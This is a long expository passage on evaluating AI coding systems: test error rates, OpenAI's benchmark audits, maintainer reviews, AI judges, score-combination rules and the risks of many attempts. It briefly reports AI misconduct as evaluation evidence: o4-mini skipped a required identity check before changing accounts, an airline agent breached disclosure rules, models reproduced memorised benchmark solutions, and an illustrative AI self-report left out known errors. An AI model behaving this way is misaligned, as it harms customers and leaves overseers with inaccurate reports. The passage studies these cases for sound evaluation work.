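For the strongest system, this gives (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.75, or 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, when an AI model issues the verdicts, but the formula works for any evaluator that returns pass or fail. It corrects the overall pass rate without identifying which candidates received the wrong verdict, so it is useful for comparing systems but not for choosing a patch to merge.

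The accuracy of the correction also depends on how well the operators know f and g. If the evaluator accepted 5 of 50 known wrong patches, the estimate of f is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. The weakest system's corrected rate could then range from 5% to 27%, even if g were known exactly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when 1 − f − g is small. With f at 40% and g at 45%, a one-point error in the reported rate changes the corrected rate by almost seven points.

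Using the same f and g for several AI systems assumes that the evaluator errs equally often on all of them. This assumption failed for PATCH-SIM, a patch filter described by Wu and colleagues. It kept all 29 correct patches in one set of machine-written repairs, but rejected 16 of 194 developer-written patches and, in a later study, three of ten correct patches from a different collection. The known patches should therefore resemble the candidates the evaluator will judge, and operators should repeat the check for each new AI system.

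Overall accuracy can't replace the two error rates. In one collection that Wu and colleagues cite, only 83 of 1,988 patches were correct, so an evaluator that rejected every patch would have been right about 96% of the time, even though it missed all 83 correct ones.

### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

Two OpenAI audits in 2026 show how often widely used tests fail such checks. In February, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

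In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of one implementation. For example, the tests for a task from the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the request, so a correct solution that uses a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the request left out. For example, the developers of SymPy had fixed three bugs in one change, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

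OpenAI picked tasks that were likely to have faults, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%. If the reviewers were right, at least that share of the benchmark is flawed, since the audit left 362 tasks unchecked. Epoch AI's estimate for the same benchmark was lower, at 5% to 10%.

Tests that no one could pass from the request alone were useful only for revealing memorised solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only` that the request doesn't mention, and the model's reasoning included a statement that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

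OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so both figures leave out any broken tasks the filter missed.

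One of the broken tasks asked for code that writes out a table of contents. The description specified the spacing exactly and showed one space at the start of an entry, but the hidden test required two. An AI system that followed the description would fail the test.

The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, while the agents and researcher did so in 4.1%. A missing assertion may be harder to notice than an unfair one, because an unfair one causes a failure that someone can investigate.

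OpenAI has an interest in these results because it sells models that both benchmarks score, and every false rejection lowers those scores. Its first audit looked only at tasks its own model had trouble with, so it could find false rejections but not false acceptances, which would be among the tasks the model passed. On the other hand, OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified and had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as its replacement, so the audits also exposed OpenAI's own mistakes, and it withdrew the recommendation. It also uses benchmark scores in safety decisions, where a score that understates a model's abilities could be dangerous.

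Datacurve, which also has a stake in the matter because it makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, reached a similar view of SWE-Bench Pro. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had an AI judge assess attempts by ten model configurations. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Random selection makes these figures easier to generalise than OpenAI's, but Datacurve calculated them by assuming the AI judge was always right.

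### Testing the tests with wrong patches

Finding false acceptances requires re-examining patches that passed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 11,041 such patches from the 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-5, an AI model, first wrote additional tests from the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests. It then rewrote any test that seemed to require one particular implementation, and added tests for lines that were connected to the change but that no test had run. Next, it wrote variants of the reference patch, each meant to contain a subtle fault and still pass the original tests. Three AI models voted on whether each variant behaved the same as the reference patch. GPT-5 then wrote a new test to catch any variant that behaved differently but passed the tests, and loosened any test that an equivalent variant failed.

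Writing tests to catch planted faults improved the first set of tests more than writing tests for unexecuted lines. The first set exposed at least one previously accepted patch as wrong on 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering the remaining lines raised this to 198, and using the faulty variants raised it to 251.

In one Django task, the code had to pass a database password to another program as an environment variable, which must be text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 AI-written patches passed even though they did not convert other kinds of value to text. They failed a new test that used a non-text password. There is some doubt that these patches were wrong. The reference patch does the conversion, but in Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue, the only request is for a different way of passing the password on, so a cautious reviewer might have labelled the patches uncertain.

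Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 had added tests tied to the behaviour of the reference patch. They revised or removed the faulty assertions. The corrected tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.78%. The top system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place.

Without those 53 tasks, the count is 1,683 patches, or about 15%. Almost a quarter of the rejections therefore come from about a tenth of the tasks, whose tests had already needed repair. This is why 15% is the safer figure to quote, though it also depends on tests written with access to the reference patch.

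Yu and colleagues found faulty tests in 53 of 500 tasks and call this 10.6% a false-negative rate, meaning the rate at which correct patches are rejected. Wu and colleagues point out that it is the share of tasks with a faulty test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. A manual study of 100 rejected patches comes closer to measuring how often the tests wrongly reject patches. Two of the researchers attributed 47 to wrong logic, 35 to incomplete fixes and the other 18 to smaller categories of error. This supports the rejections, but the researchers were classifying errors, and they might have been more sceptical of the rejections if they had been looking for correct patches.

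### Asking the maintainers

Better tests still don't measure some qualities that matter to the code's maintainers. METR asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, as if deciding whether to merge them. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

The reviewers also judged 47 patches by human developers that had passed the benchmark's tests and that the projects had merged years before. They approved 68% of these, so the standard for approval varies between people and over time. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, which gives a model with a raw rate of 34% an adjusted score of 50%.

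After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the scores from the automated tests, compared with 34.9 points before it. These gaps imply average scores of about 58% from the tests and, from the maintainers, 23% before the adjustment and 34% after it.

The adjustment is the correction for error rates with f set to zero and g to 32%, which turns the formula into m / 0.68. The adjustment therefore assumes that the maintainers never approve a bad patch, that every patch in the baseline deserved approval, and that maintainers reject good AI-written patches as often as good human ones. If some of the maintainers recognised a merged patch, the baseline would be too high and the gap too wide. The baseline is also uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. A 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 81% would put the gap between 15 and 30 points, so the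 direction of the result is more certain than its size. METR's own margin of error does not include this uncertainty.

The baseline favors the human patches because the projects had reviewed them before merging them, while the AI systems had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches.

Some of the rejected patches did not properly fix the issue or broke other code, which better tests could in principle have caught. Others were too verbose or ignored the project's standards. The maintainers could also judge how much work each patch still needed. When METR counted a patch as a success if it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the adjusted scores were still roughly half the test scores. Fussiness over final details therefore probably does not explain the gap.

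The maintainers could not run the project's automatic checks as they usually would, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests and asked them to ignore missing tests in the patches. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could come from the project or from the reviewer.

METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and they found a wrongly rejected patch on only one task. This result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI selected tasks with persistent failures and asked whether their tests could reject a correct patch, while METR checked whether the tests had wrongly rejected particular patches. METR's check would miss a faulty test unless one of those patches was correct and the test had rejected it. The 27 tasks were also not a random sample.

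Hiding the author's identity, as METR did, matters for any human review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an analysis of 659,501 pull requests in which the author's history with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did. It also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a poor indicator of the code's later quality. Merge records are therefore a poor substitute for blinded reviews in which reviewers give their reasons.

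### AI judges and their agreement with people

Maintainers can't review thousands of patches, so many evaluators use an AI model to judge readability, style and other qualities that tests miss. The model reads the request and grades the patch against written criteria. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) describes the evidence on such judges as mixed. The judges tend to favour longer answers and their own model's work, repeated runs can disagree, and a change in the instructions can reverse a verdict. In one study the paper cites, a judge detected deceptive security patches with an average accuracy of only 55.4%. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models show a systematic bias, which it calls overcorrection, when they judge code without running tests and must also explain and fix it.

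An AI judge therefore needs the same checks on known patches as a set of tests. For a quality such as readability, the known answers have to come from people, who should grade a sample without seeing the judge's grades. Simple percentage agreement is a misleading way to compare the two. If a person and a judge each approve 90% of patches, they will agree on 82% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

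κ = (a − e) / (1 − e),

where a is the observed share of agreement and e is the share expected by chance. Agreement on 90% of those patches gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, whereas perfect agreement gives 1.

The operators should calculate kappa for each criterion, because a judge can be reliable on one and not on another. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) did so for code review comments and found a kappa of 1.00 for civility but 0.64 for clarity. Most disagreements over clarity were small, and a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less, was 0.97. The weighted figure is reasonable for an average grade, but if a candidate must reach a particular grade to be accepted, a difference of one grade can reverse the decision. Agreement between two people on the same sample is a useful comparison, since a judge can hardly be expected to agree with people more than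 they agree with each other.

Kappa does not distinguish false acceptances from false rejections, so the operators also need the rate of each. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested its AI judge on 292 human-labelled cases before using it. Every solution the judge accepted was good, but it recognised only 64.6% of the good ones, so its reported success rates should be too low. Yet the same judge later accepted four of five solutions that failed a mechanical check of the code's structure. A judge that does well on one sample may still miss kinds of error that the sample lacked, and a program is cheaper and more reliable for checking structure.

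*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that even when an AI judge stayed the same, its error rate depended on which version of an AI system it was judging. Part of an apparent improvement between versions may therefore come from a change in how often the judge is wrong, so people need to label fresh samples from each version.

One way to rely less on the judge's opinion is to have the AI model write a test and base the verdict on the test's result. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* uses such a test only if it first fails on the unpatched program because of the program's behaviour. For a Django issue about inconsistent permissions on uploaded files, the generated test failed on the original program because the permission code was 0600 instead of the required 0644, and it passed on the AI system's patch. Such a test can still check too little, but people can rerun it and read its assertion.

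Readability has no such test, so evaluating it has to rely partly on the judge's opinion. In the system described in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026), AI judges only label pieces of evidence, for example by marking whether a failed check concerns the work itself or its packaging. A label needs a majority of three votes to affect the verdict. Fixed rules then turn the labels into a verdict, which appears beside the benchmark's original score. Using three votes reduces random variation but not a bias that all three share, so people still have to check a sample of the labels.

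## Combining the measurements into a score or a choice

An evaluator may have to combine several measurements into one decision, even when the reliability of each is known. This is hard when the measurements favour different candidates, because any rule for combining them depends on how much of one quality should make up for a lack of another.

Suppose the payment app can read the total from the text of a photographed restaurant bill, and the diner confirms the total before paying. The developers ask an AI system to make this work for bills with a discount line. The system submits 12 patches, and these four pass all the new tests:

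| Candidate | New tests | Old tests | Changed inputs | Time per bill | Reruns that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 200 of 200 | 970 of 1,000 | 50 ms | 20 of 20 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 200 of 200 | 820 of 1,000 | 30 ms | 20 of 20 |
| C | 4 of 4 | 197 of 200 | 990 of 1,000 | 25 ms | 20 of 20 |
| D | 4 of 4 | 200 of 200 | 985 of 1,000 | 70 ms | 17 of 20 |

The original program takes 50 ms per bill. The last column shows how many of 20 repeat runs gave the same verdict as the first.

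### Six ways to combine them

To average these results, the evaluator needs them all on a scale from 0 to 1. Four of the five are already shares, but time is not. One option is to divide the fastest candidate's time by each candidate's time, which gives A a speed score of 25/50, or 0.5. Another is to compare each candidate with the original program and give full marks to any that is no slower, using min(1, 50 ms / time). (The speedup ratio that Ma and colleagues use has a third reference point, a human expert's result.)

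The weighted mean is

Σ wᵢSᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where Sᵢ is the score on measure i and wᵢ is its weight. With equal weights, the results are:

| Candidate | Mean, speed against the fastest | Mean, speed against the original |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.894 | 0.994 |
| B | 0.931 | 0.964 |
| C | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| D | 0.838 | 0.910 |

C leads on both scales, although it breaks three tests that used to pass. A weighted mean lets a candidate make up for any loss with a large enough gain elsewhere. On the first scale, cutting the time from 50 to 25 ms adds 0.5 to the speed score, which counts as much as 100 of the 200 old tests. Few developers would knowingly accept that trade. On the second scale, A and C have the same speed score, and C leads because its 20 extra correct answers on changed inputs (0.020) outweigh its three regressions (0.015).

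Changing the speed scale also reverses the ranking of A and B, even with the same weights and measurements. B ranks above A if the evaluator rewards all extra speed, but below A if it only penalises slowing down. Rewarding all extra speed makes sense for a program that runs a billion times a month. Penalising only slowdowns makes more sense when a person is waiting for one bill, because 30 ms and 50 ms feel the same to them.

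The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

Π Sᵢ^wᵢ, with weights that sum to 1.

A low score reduces the geometric mean more than the weighted mean, and a zero on any measure makes the result zero. But C still scores 0.995 and leads on both speed scales, because 197 of 200 is not a low score. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building country rankings, explains that a geometric mean makes it harder, but not impossible, for high scores to compensate for low ones.

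A third rule caps the mean at the worst critical score. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, use it in AgentPex, a tool that checks whether AI agents followed their instructions:

score = min(lowest critical score, weighted mean).

AgentPex gives critical measures a weight of 3, important ones 2 and the rest 1. In one case, an airline's AI agent cancelled the two flights a customer wanted to cancel, and the benchmark gave it full marks. But AgentPex found four minor breaches of the rules on what the agent may tell customers. It scored compliance with those rules, a critical measure, at 85 out of 100, so the final score could not exceed 85.

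If the new and old tests are the critical measures for the bill reader, the cap lowers C's score to 0.985. That puts C behind A on the second speed scale, but C still leads on the first, where the next-highest score is 0.931. The cap works only if a serious failure gets a low score, which a percentage of passing tests doesn't ensure.

A gate is a check that a candidate must pass before its measurements are averaged. A candidate that fails scores zero or is dropped. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses a gate in a task on programming a milling machine. If a simulation shows the tool colliding with the part or gouging it, the score is zero, however close the shape is to the target. Otherwise, the score is 0.70 times the share of the surface within 0.3 mm of the target plus 0.30 times the share within 2.0 mm. A point within 0.3 mm counts in both terms and earns full credit,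 while a point between the two limits earns 30%.

In the bill-reader example, a gate that allows no regressions removes C whichever speed scale is used. Among the remaining candidates, a faster one may still give fewer correct answers on changed inputs.

Gates can also mislead if the evaluator reports only the scores of the candidates that passed. In their study of code improvements, Xue and colleagues averaged the gains in library use over only the outputs that passed the behaviour checks. The highest average among the eight combinations was 2.1 points, for mini-SWE-agent with a DeepSeek model, but only 11.5% of its valid outputs passed. Codex averaged 1.6 points, and 64.8% of its valid outputs passed. If those pass rates also held for the library tasks, counting each failure as no gain would lower the averages to about 0.2 points for mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek and 1.0 for Codex.

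With ordered priorities, the evaluator compares candidates on the most important measure and moves to the next only to break a tie. Suppose the order is new tests, old tests, changed inputs, reruns and time. All four candidates tie on new tests, C drops out on old tests, and D wins on changed inputs. The evaluator never considers D's slowness or its three inconsistent reruns. This rule allows no trade-offs, so one extra correct answer in 1,000 outweighs any difference in time. The evaluator can soften the rule by treating small differences as ties. If changed-input results within two percentage points of each other count as equal, and ties on the other measures must still be exact, A and D tie on changed inputs and A wins on reruns. But such ties can conflict. Results of 95.0% and 96.5% would tie, as would 96.5% and 98.0%, but 98.0% would beat 95.0%.

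The last rule leaves the trade-offs to the reader. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto set contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates. All four candidates here belong to it. C is the fastest, so nothing dominates it, and it can't dominate the others because, unlike C, they break nothing. Of those three, B is the fastest and D has the most correct answers on changed inputs, while A has more correct answers than B on those inputs and is faster than D. A fifth candidate that matched A on every other measure but took 60 ms would be outside the set, because A would dominate it.

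Finding the Pareto set requires no weights or common scale. *Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a search for promising research topics. The developers first ranked topics by a weighted sum of six measures, then switched to a Pareto search because the data gave them no basis for deciding how much each measure was worth relative to the others. However, the Pareto set may not narrow the choice, as in this example, and each added measure gives a poor candidate another chance to stay in the set.

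Each of the four candidates is the choice under at least one of these rules:

| Rule | Speed against the fastest | Speed against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | C | C |
| Geometric mean | C | C |
| Mean capped by new and old tests | C | A |
| No-regression gate, then weighted mean | B | A |
| Ordered priorities | D | D |
| Pareto set | A, B, C and D | A, B, C and D |

### Setting the gates and weights in advance

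The evaluator should write down and date the gates, scales, weights, and rules for handling ties and missing results before running any candidate. Otherwise, someone could look at the results first and then choose a scoring rule that makes their preferred candidate win.

A measure should have a gate if falling short on it would make a candidate unacceptable however good the rest was. For the bill reader, the developers might require

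- a pass on every new test;
- no regression that a person has confirmed;
- correct answers on at least 95% of changed inputs;
- a time of at most 55 ms, a tenth more than the original;
- the same verdict on all 20 reruns.

Only A meets all five requirements, so the evaluator can choose it without weights. If the developers had required 98% on changed inputs, no candidate would have passed. The evaluator should then accept none of them, because lowering the requirement afterwards would defeat the purpose of setting it.

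Strict gates also reject good patches. Wu and colleagues cite a study that used generated tests to filter AI-written patches. Of the patches the filter kept, 47.8% passed the benchmark, but it discarded four-fifths of all the patches that would have passed. The evaluator should try each gate on known correct patches before using it. A person should also confirm that a failed old test shows a real regression before the gate rejects a patch for it.

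Weights are harder to set because people tend to read them as statements of importance. The OECD stresses that in a weighted or geometric mean they are rates of exchange between measures. It is better to ask the developers directly what trade they would accept. Suppose they would accept an extra 10 ms for one more percentage point of correct answers on changed inputs, and the speed score is 1 − time/100 ms. The extra 10 ms lowers the speed score by 0.10, and the extra percentage point raises the changed-inputs score by 0.01, so in a weighted mean changed inputs need ten times the weight of speed.

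This calculation works because the speed score falls by the same amount for every extra millisecond. If speed is instead scored relative to the fastest candidate, slowing from 25 to 35 ms lowers the score by 0.286, but slowing from 60 to 70 ms lowers it by only 0.060, so no single weight can represent the developers' trade-off.

Equal weights still determine how much a gain on one measure offsets a loss on another, although *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that control robots, calls equal weighting a neutral default. The result also depends on how many measures there are of each kind. *FinTrace* (2026), which evaluates AI systems on financial tasks, gives nine measures equal weight. Six come from an AI judge, so the judge's opinions carry 67% of the weight. If the evaluator of the bill reader split speed into run time, processor instructions and memory, resource use would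 rise from a fifth of the total weight to three-sevenths.

Overlapping measures can also penalise one mistake more than once. AgentPex, for example, may place the same instruction in two groups of rules, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that an agent then loses marks twice for one breach. In the bill reader, one fault could lower both the old-test and changed-input scores.

Evaluators often can't foresee every choice, so a pilot helps. Yan and colleagues made two decisions about their analysis after looking at a first batch of 316 attempts by an AI system. They recorded both decisions with dates and estimated the reported results on data they produced afterwards. An evaluator can similarly tune its rule on old candidates and apply it to new ones.

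### Testing whether the ranking holds

The weights remain a judgment, so the evaluator should check whether other reasonable weights would change the result. *EmbodiedGovBench* recommends reporting the ranking under at least three sets of weights and flagging any reversals.

An evaluator can check every possible weighting for two candidates by comparing them on each measure separately. The difference between their weighted means is highest and lowest when a single measure has all the weight, so a candidate that leads on every measure leads under any weights. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026) applies this to agents that build games from written designs. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra stay in the top three places, in that order, however the benchmark weights source code inspection and two kinds of playtest. Another pair of agents swaps places if source inspection gets more weight,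 because one has better-looking code and the other makes games that play closer to the design.

When speed is scored against the original, C's lead over A in the bill-reader example is

0.020 × (weight of changed inputs) − 0.015 × (weight of old tests).

A overtakes C once old tests have more than four-thirds the weight of changed inputs, which is a small adjustment. But if speed is scored against the fastest candidate and the other four weights are equal, A overtakes C only when old tests have about 35 times the weight of each other measure, or 90% of the total. The other measures then hardly affect the score, so a gate is a simpler way to rule out regressions.

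With more candidates, it is easier to try many weightings. *DSAEval* (2026) recalculated its ranking of 13 data-science agents under 66 sets of weights for reasoning, code and final result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in 60 of them. MiMo-V2-Pro came first in the six that gave code the most weight, so it is the better choice for a reader who cares mainly about code. *FinTrace* dropped each measure in turn, and its ranking barely changed. C's lead on the bill reader is fragile under the same check. With speed scored against the original, dropping the changed-inputs measure leaves A and B tied for first place.

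The scale needs checking too, especially if it depends on the other candidates. The OECD warns that scaling against the leader makes every score depend on an extreme value that may be unreliable. Suppose a fifth patch takes 10 ms because it skips half the work. If the evaluator scales the speeds before applying its gates, A's mean falls to 0.834 and B's to 0.831. The worthless patch has made A overtake B, although neither A nor B has changed.

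Finally, the evaluator should check how easily measurement error could change the ranking. It can use a bootstrap, which draws 1,000 inputs at random from the 1,000 it tested, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often the order changes. On the second speed scale, C leads A by 0.001. If both candidates never fail on the same input, C stays ahead in about three-quarters of the resamples, so its lead could easily be chance. A's lead over B is secure because it is based on 150 inputs. The resampled units must be independent of one another. Yan and colleagues, for example, resampled whole tasks because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

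D's three inconsistent reruns could be due to chance. If all four candidates were equally likely to give an inconsistent result, three inconsistencies in 80 reruns would all fall on the same candidate about one time in 18. D is probably at fault, but the evaluator should compare it with the reference patch over more runs before rejecting it for inconsistency alone. D would still fail the time gate.

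### Choosing among many attempts

The AI system in this example made 12 attempts, and some systems make hundreds. Each attempt gives the evaluator another chance to accept a wrong candidate. Suppose a system can't solve a task at all, and its wrong candidates each have a 5% chance of passing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If 20 attempts at a task were independent, a false-acceptance rate that looks tolerable for a single candidate would give a false success on most impossible tasks. Real attempts are less independent because they often repeat the same mistake. If the tests miss that mistake, one attempt may be as likely as 20 to give a false success, and if they catch it, making 20 attempts adds little risk.

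More attempts also solve more tasks, so the best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong patch does. Suppose a system is given 100 tasks. On half of them, 80% of its attempts are correct, and on the other half, none are. The evaluator accepts every correct patch and 5% of wrong ones, and stops at the first one it accepts. An accepted patch is worth 1 if it is correct, and the last two columns subtract either 1 or 4 for each accepted patch that is wrong.

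| Attempts allowed | Correct patches | Wrong patches accepted | Net value, wrong patch costs 1 | Net value, wrong patch costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 3.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 2 | 47.6 | 5.5 | 42.1 | 25.7 |
| 3 | 49.0 | 7.7 | 41.3 | 18.1 |
| 20 | 49.4 | 32.7 | 16.7 | −81.4 |

After the second attempt, nearly all the easy tasks are done, and further attempts mostly produce false successes on the impossible ones. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in older models on the HumanEval programming problems. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and it was sometimes zero when the harm from a wrong solution outweighed the benefit of a correct one. The wrong solutions that passed were also less readable than the correct ones. Stroebl and colleagues also found that accepted solutions from weaker models were wrong more often, and *Sample,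 Mix, or Verify?* (2026) has since replicated the link between a model's accuracy and its false-positive rate. This is another reason to measure the evaluator's error rates separately for each system.

The number of attempts before the first pass is therefore evidence in itself. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which studies mathematical answers, gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong as

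(1 − α)ε / ρ,

where α is the share of all answers that are correct, ε is the false-acceptance rate and ρ is the share that pass. With ε at 5% and no false rejections, a pass rate of one in four means that about 16% of accepted candidates are wrong. At a pass rate of one in 20, wrong candidates alone would account for all the passes. Human experts who checked accepted answers in that study also found more errors among problems that had needed more attempts.

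To reduce this risk, the evaluator can set aside a final check before work begins, choose a candidate without it, freeze the choice and run the check once. If a wrong candidate that passed the first tests has an independent 5% chance of passing the final check, the risk of a false success in the 20-attempt example falls from 64% to 3.2%. But the final check may miss the same errors as the first tests, particularly if the same AI model wrote both. If half of the wrong candidates that pass the first tests also pass the final check, the risk is 32%.

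The final check loses its value if the evaluator keeps trying candidates until one passes. Each wrong candidate would have a 0.25% chance of passing both sets of tests. The chance that at least one passes would be 4.9% over 20 wrong candidates and back to 63% over 400. If the chosen candidate fails, the evaluator should report the failure or set aside fresh tests for the next round.

A study by Yan and colleagues shows how much a check can reveal when it isn't used for selection. AI systems wrote tests for reported bugs and could run them on the faulty program. Of 1,255 attempts, 722 produced a test that failed on that program, as a good test should. The researchers then ran these on the developers' fix, which the systems had never seen. They required each test to pass with the fix, give the same result when rerun and still fail after an unrelated change. Only 208 of the 722 (28.8%) met all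 three conditions.

A report should also state how many candidates the evaluator chose from, because a team that can make only one attempt learns little from a result that took 100. Wu and colleagues point out that measuring the best patch from a large pool is different from measuring the first acceptable patch within a fixed budget.

### A single score or a result profile

A leaderboard needs a single number to rank systems, and many training methods need one as the reward for each attempt. Automatic decisions need a rule that works without a person. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) describes a program that chooses which outside company should handle each request. It removes the companies that fail its gates, then scores the rest with a weight of 0.40 for completed requests, 0.25 for response time, 0.15 for cost, and 0.10 each for past incidents and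 the amount of data. A person couldn't weigh five measurements for every request. A published formula also limits favouritism, because people would notice if the evaluator changed its priorities from one candidate to the next.

A score can be useful for a decision and still describe poorly what it measures. Sharma and colleagues gave two older models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, nearly equal scores of 62.6 and 62.9. In their records, o4-mini was the only model that skipped a required identity check before changing a customer's account, which it did seven times. A company choosing between the two would want to know that, but couldn't learn it from the scores.

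In training, the weights also affect the resulting system. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems with few calls to outside tools. With a weight of 0.2 on accuracy and 0.8 on limiting calls, the model solved 71.5% of problems with an average of 0.6 calls. Reversing the weights raised accuracy to 78.7% and the average to 1.1 calls. The most accurate model, at 80.0%, came from weights of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on limiting calls, so giving a goal more weight doesn't always improve the result on it. The study describes its method as robust to the choice of weights, which is fair for the balanced settings but not for the one with 0.8 on limiting calls.

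A result profile keeps these differences visible and lets readers apply their own priorities. For example, a hospital and a games company may reasonably choose different candidates from the same measurements. Wu and colleagues don't give their evidence profile an overall score, because strong evidence on one point doesn't make up for weak evidence on another.

However, readers usually have to choose something, so they combine the measurements anyway. They may do it by instinct, with weights they never state, or look only at the measure they already favoured. Companies can advertise whichever measurement makes them look good. Readers may also skip a long profile, and the OECD's handbook lists ease of interpretation among the advantages of a single index.

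This objection is a good reason to publish a decision rule, but not to withhold the measurements. The evaluator should always publish the profile, because readers can calculate a score from it but can't recover it from a score. The evaluator should add a score only when a decision requires one, and only after applying the gates. It should publish the formula with the score, since the OECD attributes many misreadings of composite indexes to a lack of transparency about how they are produced. The request-routing program follows this practice by storing each score with its components, the winner's margin and the version of the rule. Its operators raised the weight of response time from 0.15 to 0.25 after a trial, and the stored version shows which rule produced each decision.

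### A model report for candidate A

The report below shows how an evaluator might present candidate A. The details are invented. The final check uses 1,000 new bills that were not used in the selection.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Decision | Accept for a maintainer's review. Candidate A met all five gates and passed the final check. |
| Candidate | Patch to the bill reader, version 3.2, frozen before testing. The evaluator stored its digest. |
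| Selection | The AI system submitted 12 candidates. Eight failed a new test, and A was the only one of the other four to meet every gate. The evaluator dated the gates before the first run. |
| New tests | 4 of 4 pass. The app's developers wrote them, and the AI system saw neither the tests nor their results. |
| Old tests | 200 of 200 pass. No known regressions. |
| Changed inputs | 970 of 1,000 correct (95% confidence interval 95.7% to 97.9%). Of the 30 errors, 22 involve a tip printed below the total and 8 involve two currencies. |
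| Time | 50 ms per bill, the same as the original program. Candidate B took 30 ms but misread 18% of the changed inputs. |
| Memory | No measurement. |
| Repeatability | 20 of 20 reruns agree. On this evidence, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14%. All runs used one type of machine. |
| Final check | 966 of 1,000 new bills correct (95.3% to 97.6%), against a requirement of 95% set in advance. The evaluator ran this check once. |
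| Evaluator's own check | The original program failed and the reference patch passed. Two other correct patches passed, and five of six known wrong patches failed. |
| Self-report | The AI system claimed that all tests passed and that speed was unchanged. The measurements agree. It did not mention tips or second currencies. |
| Who did what | The developers wrote the request and the new tests. An outside evaluator ran every test and issued the verdict. |
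| Still uncertain | Six errors in the final check have no known cause. The request does not specify which total to read when a bill shows two currencies. |
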